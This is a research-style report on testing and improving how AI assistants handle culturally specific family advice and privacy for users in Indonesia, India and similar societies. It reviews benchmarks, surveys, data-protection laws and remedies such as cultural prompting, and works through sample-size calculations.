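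Before the test, about 20 Indonesians should read each hint and say what the writer wants. If they disagree, the assessor should drop the hint, because it would be unfair to mark a model down for missing a need that local people don't see either. Other Indonesians then rate the replies without knowing which version produced them. They judge whether each reply recognised what the user needed and whether it would be acceptable to someone in her position.

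| Possible reply to the hint | Need recognised? | Acceptable? | Type of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A message asking the uncle for a loan | No | No | Language: it reverses who wants to borrow |
| Tips on budgeting for school fees | No | No | Social norm, if the model understood the words |
| A refusal that calls the uncle *kamu* | Yes | No | Social norm: *kamu* ("you") is too familiar for an uncle |
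| An offer to help her decline, with a draft that addresses him as *Paman* ("Uncle") and thanks him | Yes | Yes | None |

When a reply misses what the user needs, the assessor checks whether the problem is language or social norms by opening a new chat, pasting in the hint and asking who wants to borrow money and what the writer has to pay. A wrong answer indicates that the model misunderstood the words. If the answer is right, the model understood the words but missed what they implied.

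When the system recognises the need but its reply isn't acceptable, raters say whether a native speaker would write the offending sentence to anyone. If not, the problem is language, but if a native speaker might write it to a friend and never to an uncle, the problem is a social norm. Some cases will remain unclear because honorifics belong to both grammar and manners, and Oh and colleagues warn that the two causes can be inseparable.

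In an invented test, an assistant receives 40 requests, each phrased once directly and once as a hint. It recognises the need in 38 of the direct versions and 26 of the hints. It recognises 25 requests in both versions, 13 only when they are direct, one only as a hint, and one in neither. If phrasing made no difference, the 14 requests with different results should split about evenly. A split as uneven as 13 to 1 would happen by chance only about once in 500 tests, so the assistant has trouble with hints.

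The system missed 14 hints. In the follow-up chats, it got the facts wrong for three of them and right for 11. Better Indonesian might fix those three, but fixing the other 11 would require a model that can infer what an Indonesian writer leaves unsaid.

The assessor should also include messages that don't ask for anything, such as one saying that the uncle has repaid his loan. Otherwise, an assistant could pass by offering to write a refusal whenever someone mentioned a relative and money. Kim and colleagues found that models also made this kind of error, treating simple remarks as requests.

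An assistant may reasonably respond to a vague hint by asking what the user wants, and raters should decide whether that is acceptable. *PragAlign* (Zhong and Hachisuka, 2026) compared a system that sometimes asks such questions with two others. Nine Chinese speakers ranked it significantly better, but three Japanese speakers showed no significant preference overall. The two groups chose the same favourite in five of ten scenarios, compared with the three or four expected if they had chosen at random. With so few raters, this is weak evidence that Chinese and Japanese tastes differ, but it doesn't support using raters from one East Asian country to judge replies for another.

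A weakness with hints matters more if users hint often, and the company can estimate how often they do from its logs. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 Indonesian requests are hints. The assistant recognised 95 per cent of direct requests and 65 per cent of hints, so about six users in 1,000 would miss out on help because they hinted instead of asking directly. If raters also found the replies to 8 of the 40 direct requests unacceptable, about 196 of the other 980 users would get a reply that local people consider wrong for the situation. In that case, the company should fix the replies to direct requests first.

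## Decide whether a difference in service is unfair

An assistant that misses an Indonesian user's hints, or suggests something her family would never accept, serves her differently than it serves an American user. Whether the difference is unfair depends on what she loses and whether other users lose as much.

### Three complaints

The simplest complaint is that users in collectivist societies get less useful answers than other people with the same need. An assessor can check this by running the advice audit and the paired-phrasing test for both groups and comparing the ratings. Different replies alone don't show that one group gets worse help. If the assistant tells a woman in Ohio to see a lawyer about her divorce and a woman in Java to speak to her uncle first, both may have received the best advice available.

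Two users may also get equally good help, but one may have to disclose more to get it. Suppose a woman in Chicago gets usable advice about a job offer after mentioning her salary and her rent. A woman in Jakarta gets an equally good answer only after also explaining that she lives with her parents, that her father expects to be asked, and that she pays her brother's school fees. She has disclosed five personal facts, while the woman in Chicago has disclosed two. An assessor can measure this difference by counting the facts each user gave before the first reply that local raters judged acceptable. Counting everything a user discloses in the whole conversation would not measure it, because people who tell a chatbot a lot may simply want to.

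The most serious complaint is that an assistant pushes people towards values they don't hold. Advice that departs from a national average doesn't show this, so the dilemma audit can't settle it. An assessor needs to know what each user wanted beforehand and whether the assistant kept steering them away from it after they had said so. Researchers could privately ask people how much say parents should have in a decision, give a random half the assistant's usual advice and the rest only factual information, then ask again a month later. A larger shift in the first group would show that the advice had influenced people. It would be harder to say whether that influence was wrong, since people also change their minds for good reasons.

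Fixing one of these problems can cause another. An assistant that asks more questions may give better answers, but users give up some privacy by responding. An assistant that assumes every Indonesian wants what most Indonesians want may help more people on average but press the rest towards values they reject.

### Whose values should the advice fit?

Some researchers want advice to fit the values of the place where the user lives. *A Unified Framework to Quantify Cultural Intelligence of AI* (Dev, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2026), a Google Research paper, gives four reasons. A model can't be truly helpful if it ignores unstated norms, and it may cause offence that only someone who knows the culture would notice. Communities that it serves badly miss out on the technology's benefits. A model that reproduces one dominant culture everywhere also imposes that culture's values and crowds out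 other views of the world.

I think the best argument on this side is that an assistant has no neutral position to take. "Set boundaries with your parents" is also a local custom, so an assistant that gives this advice to an Indonesian user is still judging her by an average, in this case an American one. She also has to live with the result, so an adviser who doesn't know that refusing her uncle a loan could lose her the whole family's goodwill is a bad adviser, whatever she values. Relational accounts of privacy add that the information isn't hers alone. If relatives co-own a family secret, as communication privacy management holds, an assistant that treats it as one user's property favors her over her relatives.

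On the opposing view, an assistant fitted to national opinion can fail someone who disagrees with that opinion, such as a woman of 23 whose parents have found her a husband she doesn't want. Most people around her may think she should accept him. The assistant would then repeat what her aunts have already told her, when she may have turned to it because nobody else would say anything different. The philosopher Susan Moller Okin's 1999 essay *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?* argues more generally that the people who speak for a culture are often its older men, so deferring to the culture can mean deferring to them at the expense of young women. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights also requires the free and full consent of both spouses to a marriage, whatever their community prefers.

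Writers who want AI to take culture more seriously accept much of this. *Global AI Cultures*, an opinion column in *Communications of the ACM*, rejects cultural essentialism, which reduces a culture to stereotypes. It also rejects the idea that AI has no culture. It quotes the critic Raymond Williams, who wrote that social and economic groups within a nation have cultures of their own. Dev and colleagues likewise warn against reinforcing dominant sub-cultures. When nothing indicates the user's culture, they want the model to acknowledge the ambiguity and avoid a Western default.

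The argument from individual rights also has a limit. Many women want their parents to find them a husband, and an assistant that urges such a woman to assert her independence overrides her choice too. A woman who wants to refuse a match needs local knowledge most, because she has to know which relative might take her side and whether refusing openly would put her in danger.

An assistant should therefore use local norms to predict what will happen, and the user's own values to decide what to recommend. When users haven't said what they want, clues such as language or location don't help much, because the woman who refuses the match and the woman who welcomes it both write in Indonesian.

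### An example with 100 users

In an example with invented numbers, 100 Indonesians ask an AI system about taking a job abroad. Sixty want their family consulted first and 40 don't, but none of them says which they prefer.

| What the assistant does | Served among the 60 | Served among the 40 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fits its advice to the majority | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Uses an individualist default | 0 | 40 | 40 |
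| Asks first, and misreads one user in ten | 54 | 36 | 90 |

Asking first serves the most people, and would still do so if the assistant misread almost four in ten users. But it requires all 100 users to disclose one more thing about themselves.

To judge fairness, we also need a comparison group. Suppose that only 20 of 100 Americans want their family consulted. The individualist default then serves 80 Americans and 40 Indonesians. Fitting the advice to each country's majority serves 80 Americans and 60 Indonesians. A gap of 20 remains because Indonesians in this example are more divided, which leaves more of them in the minority. Asking users first serves 90 in each country.

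These totals give every mistake the same weight. Suppose that wrongly telling someone to decide alone does 1 unit of harm, while wrongly telling someone to defer to the family does *w* units. Fitting the majority then does 40*w* units of harm and the individualist default does 60, so the individualist default does less harm whenever *w* is above 1.5. For the woman resisting a marriage, *w* could be far higher. But it could be below 1 if, for example, the individualist advice is to cut off relatives the user depends on. The safer default therefore depends on how much harm each mistake does, not only on how many users prefer each kind of advice.

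With *w* at 5, asking first causes 6 × 1 + 4 × 5 = 26 units of harm, plus any harm from the extra disclosure. It causes less harm than the individualist default as long as answering the question harms each user by less than (60 − 26) / 100 = 0.34 units.

The burden could easily be greater for someone whose mother reads her phone. She might also lie. If 20 of the 40 dissenters give the answer their parents would want, the assistant serves only 20 of the 40: 18 who were honest and two who lied but whom it misread in their favour. It still serves 54 of the other 60. The total of 74 is better than 60, but the assistant serves 90% of people who agree with their families and only 50% of those who don't.

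A company should also be careful about whom it asks. If it puts the question only to people who write in Indonesian, it intrudes on their privacy more than on Americans'.

### What is known about unequal performance

Researchers have tested models in many languages, but in most of them the tests are too narrow to show how much worse the models' help is. Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues (2026), in *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World*, audited 51 collections of tests covering 219 languages. The ten best-resourced languages had tests for a median of 14 kinds of task. For 160 low-resource languages, tests typically covered only one to three kinds, often translation or text classification. These languages had almost no safety tests.

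The content of the datasets is also a problem. Each dataset can cover several languages, and in 56 per cent of the combinations of dataset and language, the material was translated from English. Only 36 per cent was originally written in that language. A translated test can show that a model understands Indonesian, but its questions may describe an American family. Uppadhyay and colleagues also found that only eight of the 51 datasets reported the backgrounds of the people who labelled the data, such as their origin or education.

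*MCEval* (Huang, Yang and Zhang, 2025) compares 13 cultures, each in 13 languages. One question describes a guest who gives a clock at a birthday party in China, where people consider this unlucky, and asks whether the gift respects the friend's traditions. A second version changes the gift to tea, which should change the answer, and a third changes the guest's nationality, which should not. Scores on the original and reworded questions mostly differed by 10 to 30 per cent, which the researchers attribute to models having seen the original material in training.

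Llama-3.3-70B, an American model, did better on most of the cultures in English than in other languages. A user might therefore have to give up her own language to get better cultural knowledge, and having to do so is a form of worse help. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, did best on Chinese culture when tested in Chinese. In the same study, methods intended to make models more culturally aware seemed to work in English, but in the local language they worsened performance for some cultures, by as much as 66.7 per cent.

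That last figure is the worst case, and small samples may have exaggerated it. The test's 39,897 questions on cultural awareness are versions and translations of only 1,023 items, of which 47 are Indonesian. Nine of the 13 languages are European, and none is Indian or African. The researchers ran each test once, with a setting that lets answers vary at random, and other models have since overtaken both. A model's answer to a question about a clock is also weak evidence of how well it gives family advice. The study supports a claim of unequal cultural knowledge, but an assessor would still have to measure whether this leads to worse help with people's problems.

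### Do any tests compare privacy across cultures?

Tests of whether models respect privacy are even less suited to judging fairness between cultures. Wang and Zhang (2026) built *MPCI-Bench* from 1,026 pairs of cases based on contextual integrity. Each pair uses one photograph in two situations, such as sending a picture of someone in traditional dress to a cultural archive or to an employer screening applicants. They asked 11 models whether each flow of information was appropriate, then had the models carry out the task using tools such as email.

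The models were better at judging what the norms required than at following them. GPT-4o gave the right judgement in 88.5 per cent of the cases it was about to act on, yet it shared the image in 90.4 per cent of the cases where it shouldn't have. For GPT-5, the figures were 89.7 and 56.9 per cent. An assessor should therefore test what an assistant does with information about a user's relatives, and not rely on asking it whether sharing would be right.

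Wang and Zhang acknowledge that their benchmark "does not fully capture cross-cultural variation in privacy expectations". The way they built it suggests a more serious limitation, because they used GPT-4o, an American model, to generate the situations and label which were appropriate, and five computer science graduate students checked only a sample of 50. Two other benchmarks they describe, GOLDCOIN and PrivaCI-Bench, draw on American health and children's privacy laws and on European data-protection law. An assistant could get full marks even if it applied American norms to every Indonesian family.

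Among the works they cite, DIPA2 comes closest to a cross-cultural test. It is a set of images annotated with how people from different cultures perceive privacy, so it records people's judgements rather than an assistant's behaviour. A proper test could take separate labels for Indonesians and Americans from a vignette survey, then check whether an assistant working for each group follows that group's labels. It should also report how much people within each group disagreed, because if 55 per cent of Indonesians would let a mother see her daughter's medical question, the majority label doesn't reflect the views of the other 45 per cent.

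### What the law protects

Data-protection law is relevant to the privacy complaint, but a company can obey it fully and still give bad advice. India, Nigeria and Indonesia all have general laws on personal data, which cover a chatbot conversation when it contains information about an identifiable person. These laws also apply to American companies. Templars' *NDPC Issues the Nigeria Data Protection Act General Application and Implementation Directive* (2025) explains that Nigeria's Act applies to foreign organisations that process the data of people in Nigeria. Indonesia's law applies abroad in a similar way, according to the legal guide Chambers (2026). India's Act covers foreign companies that offer goods or services to people in India.

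The three countries are at different stages. India passed its Act in 2023 but is bringing it into force gradually. Since 13 November 2026, companies have been able to apply to become consent managers, which will help people control the consents they give. *DPDP Dilemma* (Verma, 2026) questions whether the board handling the applications is ready. The main operational rules take full effect only on 13 May 2027, according to *The $1 trillion digital ambition hits its regulatory clock* (Sharma, 2026).

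Nigeria is further along. Its Act also dates from 2023, and a detailed directive took effect on 19 September 2025, according to Anigbogu's *From principles to practice*. Mondaq's *GAID 2025 Unpacked Series II* reports that organisations using AI to process personal data must guarantee people's right not to be subject to purely automated processing.

Indonesia's law dates from 2022, but the government signed its implementing regulation only on 16 July 2026. Companies face sanctions under the regulation from 16 January 2027, including fines of up to 2 per cent of annual revenue, according to *PDP Law Updates* (2026), a summary by the law firm Assegaf Hamzah & Partners. The regulation's official explanation lists AI as a technology for which companies must assess the risks to people's data.

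Harian Jogja's *Kemkomdigi Siapkan Satgas Jelang Pembentukan Badan Pengawas Data Pribadi* (2026) reports that the authority that should enforce all this did not yet exist in early November, when a draft decree to create it was with the president. Rules on sending data to the United States are also unsettled, which matters for any assistant that stores its conversations there. The Jakarta Post's *New rules likely to unlock cross-border data flows* (2026) describes a trade deal in which Indonesia recognised American data protection as adequate, although the new regulation leaves such decisions to that authority.

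None of the three laws gives a family rights over information as a group. India's Act protects the "Data Principal", which IANS's *Personal data protection* (2026) defines as the individual to whom the data relates. Nigeria's and Indonesia's rules also give rights to individuals. Critics who regard individual consent as an American assumption therefore have to explain why these governments adopted it too. They could reply that lawmakers borrowed it from Europe, but an assistant must still follow the law.

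A relative can still have rights as an individual. If a user types in her sister's debts, the information is also the sister's personal data. Indonesia's regulation requires companies to notify people within 30 business days of collecting their data indirectly. The law firm's examples of indirect sources are affiliates, vendors, public sources and corporate transactions, so it is unclear whether the duty covers information that users type into chats. If it does, the company might have to tell the sister that it holds information about her debts, and she could probably guess who supplied it.

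Nigeria's directive also has an article on individuals who process data for household or personal purposes, and Mondaq's *GAID 2025 Unpacked* describes it as increasing their obligations. If so, a Nigerian user who types her sister's debts into a chatbot might have legal obligations to her sister, though a regulator may have little interest in policing private conversations.

A right held by the whole family would protect the sister in some cases, but it would also help the parents of the woman who doesn't want to marry. They could argue that a conversation about the match concerned the family, and demand to read it.

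## Choose a remedy and test whether it works

An audit might show that an assistant gives Indonesian users unsuitable family advice, or that a mother can read her daughter's chats on a shared phone. Possible remedies range from adding a sentence to the model's instructions to building a new model. Researchers have mostly tested the simpler ones, usually by checking whether a model's survey answers move closer to a country's average. Hardly anyone has tested whether these remedies give users better help.

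### Name the user's country

Cultural prompting means telling a model which country or culture its user belongs to so that it adapts its answers. A developer can add this to an assistant's standing instructions in minutes. In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, Tao and colleagues told GPT models to answer as an average person born and living in a given country. On their cultural map, this cut the average distance between GPT-4o's answers and the real countries from 2.42 to 1.57 units, and it improved the match for 71 per cent of 107 countries and territories. For Jordan, the distance fell from 4.10 to 0.36. But it rose from 0.20 to 2.43 for Finland, which GPT-4o had matched almost perfectly by default, and from 2.40 to 3.94 for Taiwan.

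In *The American Ghost in the Machine*, Luther and Brown (2025) tried the same remedy on eight models and six countries, using Hofstede's questionnaire. Naming the country reduced the total distance for seven of the models. DeepSeek-V3.1's total fell from 1,037 to 792, or 24 per cent. The paper gives 30.87 per cent because it divides the fall by the later figure instead of the earlier one. Llama 3.1 moved away from the named country in five of six cases, and its total rose by a reported 27 per cent.

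Across the eight models, the distance fell by 22 per cent for India, 19 for Japan and 17 for China, but rose by 4 per cent for Iran and 14 for France. When they were supposed to be French, all eight models gave answers closer to American scores than to French ones.

Developers can also use software to search for a better instruction. In *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models*, Eren, Cook and colleagues (2026) had one model propose wordings, scored each by the resulting distance on Tao and colleagues' map, and tested the best one on countries left out of the search. Naming the country had already helped all five models. The best automatic wording worked better than that for every model except Llama 3.3, and it cut Llama 4's average distance from 2.01 to 0.82. Eren and colleagues warn that a smaller distance on ten survey questions may not lead to appropriate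 behaviour in open-ended conversation.

These tests also differ from how people would use a product. The researchers told the model to be an average Jordanian, whereas an assistant needs to be told that its user is Jordanian. A doctor who learns that a patient comes from Jordan doesn't start answering as the average Jordanian would. The dilemma audit was closer to real use. In that audit, naming a country usually moved the advice towards the family's side, but no local people judged whether the new advice was better.

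### Reply in the user's language

An assistant that answers Indonesians in Indonesian doesn't need to ask where they live. In their other December 2025 study, Luther and Brown compared using the local language with naming the country. They added up the differences from China's scores on Hofstede's six dimensions across six models, so dividing each total by 36 gives the average difference per dimension.

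| Language and instruction | Total distance from China | Average per dimension | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, no country named | 1,349.75 | 37.5 | |
| Chinese, no country named | 1,145.25 | 31.8 | −15.2% |
| Chinese, China named | 1,059.00 | 29.4 | −21.5% |
| English, China named | 947.75 | 26.3 | −29.8% |

Naming China in an English prompt worked about twice as well as switching to Chinese, and better than doing both. It still left a difference of 26 points per dimension. Luther and Brown count a model as close at 15 points or less, and as loosely close at up to 20. GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-V3.1 did not come within 20 points of China under any condition.

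These distances also vary between studies. With no country named, DeepSeek-V3's total distance from the United States was 68.5 in this study and 97.1 in the eight-model one, while DeepSeek-V3.1's was 76.25 and 52.13. DeepSeek-V3 was therefore the closer of the two in this study but the farther in the other. The studies used different numbers of runs, and each set the constants in Hofstede's formulas from its own results, so the percentages above are only a rough guide.

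Tests based on advice give different results from questionnaires. In *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, Won and Hu (2026) gave eight models 600 questions from an English-language advice forum. In one condition, the model read and answered the question in one of 12 other languages, and software translated the answer back into English. In the other, the model was told to respond as a native speaker of that language but answered in English.

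One question was about a boyfriend who answers every criticism with "I didn't mean to". Answering in Korean, GPT-5.5 suggested telling him that the criticism was meant to help the relationship. Answering in English as a Korean speaker, it suggested demanding that he take responsibility. When the models had to choose between confronting someone, withdrawing and taking a less direct approach, they chose confrontation in 34.1 per cent of cases when answering in English without a role, 32.3 per cent when answering in English as a native speaker of another language, and 28.8 per cent when answering in that language. The answers given as a native speaker also contained less practical help, such as working out what to say and when.

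Replying in Korean may not make advice more Korean. The 12 languages included German, Dutch and Swedish, and in most of the 12 the models confronted people less when using the language itself than when playing a native speaker. The cause may therefore be working outside English, or translation, rather than the speakers' culture. AI models scored the answers, and Won and Hu had no native speakers judge them.

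A language is also a poor clue to culture when many countries share it, as with Arabic, Spanish or English. A Nigerian who writes in English gets no benefit from language matching. An assistant should still reply in the user's language, because people need to understand the reply, but a company shouldn't count on this to make the advice fit the user's culture.

### Ask what matters to the user

Asking users avoids guessing from their nationality or language. The best evidence on what to ask comes from the October 2026 study *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, which recruited more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Participants completed general values questionnaires, then chose realistic dilemmas, ranked the values that mattered in each and wrote an answer.

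The general questionnaires barely predicted those rankings. When a person had ranked two values in a dilemma, their questionnaire put the two in the same order about 53 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss. One reason is that priorities change with the subject. Participants gave conformity more weight than self-direction in dilemmas about law and rights (0.201 against 0.153), but they gave self-direction far more weight than conformity in dilemmas about personal life choices (0.361 against 0.115).

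An assistant would therefore learn little from a values quiz at sign-up about how to advise someone on a job abroad. The assistant should ask about the decision at hand, with a question such as "Is there anyone whose wishes you want to take into account?" People's rankings for a specific dilemma did carry over into what they wrote. An AI judge rated 34.9 per cent of the answers as clearly following the stated order of priorities, compared with only 12.5 per cent when the researchers swapped the top two priorities.

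Nobody in this study received advice from an assistant, so the study supports the choice of question but not the claim that asking it improves the service. The earlier example, in which asking served 90 of 100 users, used invented numbers and assumed that people could answer honestly.

### Train on local data

Training changes the model itself. Communications of the ACM's *Aligning AI with Culture* describes several projects, including Maritaca AI's models for Brazil and the African research network Masakhane. In India, the government-backed BharatGen project released a model in February 2025 with 2.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). About 25 per cent of its training data was in Indian languages, compared with roughly 0.01 per cent for large mainstream models.

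More Indian text should improve a model's Hindi or Marathi, but the article reports no test of whether Indian users get more suitable advice. It lists the obstacles: communities lack money, their data can be biased, and people disagree about who should govern the model and whose consent it needs. A model built by a local developer also may not reflect local values, as with the Chinese models that gave American-looking survey answers.

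Local models can also go out of date quickly. PROMPTS, a text-message service for pregnant women and new mothers in Kenya, Ghana and Nigeria, trained its own model for African languages because commercial ones were too weak. It reached about 350,000 women. Commercial models later outperformed its Swahili version, but waiting for them would have left many women without answers.

### What eight local services changed and gave up

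*Designing Culturally Aligned AI Systems For Social Good in Non-Western Contexts* (Varuvel Dennison, Jain and colleagues, 2026) examines PROMPTS and seven other services. The eight services covered health, farming, education and law in seven countries and 18 languages. In mid-2025, the researchers interviewed 17 developers and subject experts about how they had adapted the technology.

| What developers changed | Services | Example |
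|---|---|---|
| People check answers or take over | 6 | Doctors review every reply from CataractBot, which serves eye-surgery patients |
| Instructions to the model | 5 | Shiksha Copilot, which writes lesson plans, requests Indian examples because the model kept suggesting foods like Caesar salad |
| Answers drawn from an approved library | 5 | In Andhra Pradesh, FarmerChat uses only the state's own farming guidance |
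| Training or retraining a model | 5 | ReadAI, a reading test, collected about 2,500 hours of speech from 180,000 children |
| Glossaries of local terms | 4 | FarmerChat links Bhojpuri words to Hindi ones |

Each improvement had a drawback. VetBot's developers tried adding Tamil dialect words for animal illnesses to the bot's instructions, but the list kept growing, so they asked farmers to write in standard Tamil. Shiksha Copilot's team divided the state of Karnataka into three regions and left teachers to supply the finer local detail. ASHABot, for community health workers, asked users to wait at least 30 seconds between messages. When it couldn't answer a question, it sent the question to local experts, who often replied after the patient had gone.

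Developers worked on accuracy and obvious dangers. Their most serious omission was bias over caste, culture or identity, which they ignored for lack of time and money. A service can therefore fit Indian users well overall and still treat a Dalit woman, from a group at the bottom of the caste order, worse than her neighbours.

The study shows what developers did but not how well it worked. It includes no interviews with users, and none of the services gives family advice. Two of the four researchers had helped build three of the systems, although they weren't among the interviewees. Varuvel Dennison and colleagues conclude that people mattered more than technical skill. This is plausible because six of the eight services relied on people every day.

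A company with millions of users can't have a person read every reply, but it could copy how PROMPTS divides the work. A small program sorts nearly 12,000 questions a day and the AI handles about 80 per cent of them, which still leaves staff with about 2,400 a day, including the urgent and medical ones. A family-advice assistant could send messages about violence or forced marriage to trained local staff in the same way, as long as users know a person may read them.

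### Protect chats on a shared phone

None of these remedies stops a relative from opening the app. To keep chats private if that happens, a company could offer chats hidden behind a second code, chats that delete themselves, or a separate profile for each person. Ur and Wang's *A Cross-Cultural Framework for Protecting User Privacy in Online Social Media* proposes judging privacy options by whether companies both offer and explain them in ways that support users around the world. Separate accounts and a secret photo gallery aroused suspicion in Bangladesh, so options for phones that relatives inspect must also avoid doing so.

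If chats expire by default for everybody, an empty history is normal and doesn't suggest that the user deleted something. But users would also lose advice they wanted to keep, so the app would need an easy way to save a reply. Any details from the chat in the assistant's memory must expire too.

There seem to be no trials of these controls in chatbots. The nearest evidence comes from Twitter. *Privacy protection and self-disclosure across societies* (Liang, Shen and Fu, 2016) sampled 3.3 million accounts from more than 100 societies and found a stronger positive link between using privacy settings and revealing one's location in collectivist societies than in individualist ones. That fits the idea that such controls matter more where people give more weight to others' opinions. But the users chose their own settings, so the settings may not have caused the disclosure, and hiding a location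 from strangers is a different problem from hiding a chat from one's mother.

### Predict privacy settings from culture

A company might instead set privacy options automatically, using what people in the user's country usually accept. In *Cross-Cultural Privacy Prediction*, Li, Kobsa and colleagues (2017) tested how well this could work. They asked 9,625 people in eight countries, including China and India, whether six imagined uses of personal data were acceptable.

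The effect of context varied by country. Compared with data collection that brought no benefit, the odds that people would accept collection that benefited the community were 128 per cent higher in China but only 24 per cent higher in the United States. Yet adding Hofstede's culture scores barely improved predictions for individuals. A model that used each person's age, attitudes and other details, along with the scenario, was right 76.16 per cent of the time without the scores and 76.80 per cent with them, or about six more correct predictions in every 1,000.

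Hofstede's scores worked slightly better than the name of the country (76.35 per cent), which Li and colleagues take as a reason to prefer them. But every participant in a country gets the same scores, so they add no information about a person beyond the country's name. The scores probably did better only because the prediction software could use numbers more easily than names.

Li and colleagues suggest working out a user's country from their internet address and recommending settings to match. Applying those settings without asking would be reckless, because nearly a quarter of the predictions were wrong. The scenarios also covered only data shared with companies, employers and governments, so the method doesn't help a user who is worried about what her husband might see.

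### When adapting makes things worse

Adapting a model's answers to a stated country can replace an American stereotype with a local one. When Luther and Brown named Japan, the models' answers showed less interest in free time than real Japanese respondents' answers did. In the October 2026 study, naming the culture brought models' answers closer to the community's on average, but they varied less than people's did. The models' answers were also closer to what participants thought their community valued than to what participants themselves valued, and closer to the answers of adults under 45 than to those of older adults.

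That is worst for people who disagree with those around them, such as the woman resisting an arranged match. Differences between groups within a culture were nearly as large as those between cultures (0.306 compared with 0.354 on the study's measure), so even a perfect national average would be wrong for many people.

Adapting also requires the system to learn or infer who the user is. To know that a woman's father expects a say in her career, an assistant must ask her, remember it or guess it from her messages, and each creates information that someone else could find. If the advice improves, she may trust the assistant with more. People in an earlier interview study said they told chatbots more when the chatbots seemed empathic. Advice better suited to her family could lead her to disclose her sister's debts and her brother's drinking, even though the chatbot stores this information exactly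 as before.

A company can limit this by using the answer to "whose wishes matter?" only in the conversation where the user gives it, and by fixing storage and shared-phone controls before making the assistant more appealing. It should also test for the effect, because a remedy that raises satisfaction may also reduce privacy.

### A trial with enough users

Suppose a company wants to test whether asking about the user's priorities improves advice on family decisions. It randomly gives half its participants the current assistant and half a version that asks first. Before the chat, participants privately tell the researchers what they want the decision to take into account. Afterwards, they rate from 1 to 5 how well the advice accounted for these priorities.

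Say that a gain of 0.3 points would be worth having, and that ratings have a standard deviation of 1. The company accepts a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and wants 80 per cent power, meaning that it would detect a real gain of this size four times in five. The standard formula uses 1.96 for the first requirement and 0.84 for the second:

Users per arm = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 1² / 0.3² ≈ 175

That makes 350 people in one country. To support the critics' claim, though, the company must show that the remedy helps Indonesians *more* than Americans. It now has four groups, and random variation in all four affects the result:

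Users per group = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 1² / 0.3² ≈ 350

The total of 1,400 people is enough only if the gains differ by at least 0.3 points. Detecting a difference of 0.15 points would require about 1,400 people in each group.

A company might run the smaller trial in each country to save money. Suppose the gain is 0.30 in Indonesia and 0.15 in the United States. With 175 people per arm, the first gain is statistically significant and the second isn't. But the difference between the gains is 0.15 with a standard error of 0.15, which could well be chance, so a manager couldn't conclude from these results that the remedy works only for Indonesians.

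The rating should concern each person's own priorities, not the national average. If half of Indonesian users want advice that scores 2 on a scale of individualism and half want 4, an assistant that gives everybody a 3 matches the national average but gives nobody the advice they want. Asking people which reply they prefer is also inadequate. When the October 2026 study examined users' explanations for preferring one chatbot reply to another, 55.7 per cent mentioned helpfulness and only 11.4 per cent mentioned agreement with their values.

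Participants should bring their own problems. A ready-made dilemma, such as Jeripity Venkata's example of an eldest child who says of their parents, "they say they will be fine but I can see they are struggling", is useful for comparing advice, but participants who discuss it reveal no secrets of their own that they might later regret sharing. With participants' permission, coders count the personal facts in each chat, separating facts about the user from facts about relatives. A month later, the researchers ask participants in private whether they wish they had left anything out and whether anyone else saw the conversation.

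Detecting an increase in regret takes a larger sample than detecting a gain in ratings. If 8 per cent of users regret something they told the current assistant and 14 per cent regret something they told the new one, a trial with 175 people per arm has less than an even chance of detecting the increase. An 80 per cent chance would require about 425 per arm. A company that plans its trial around ratings alone could therefore detect the gain in ratings, miss the increase in regret and release the new version.
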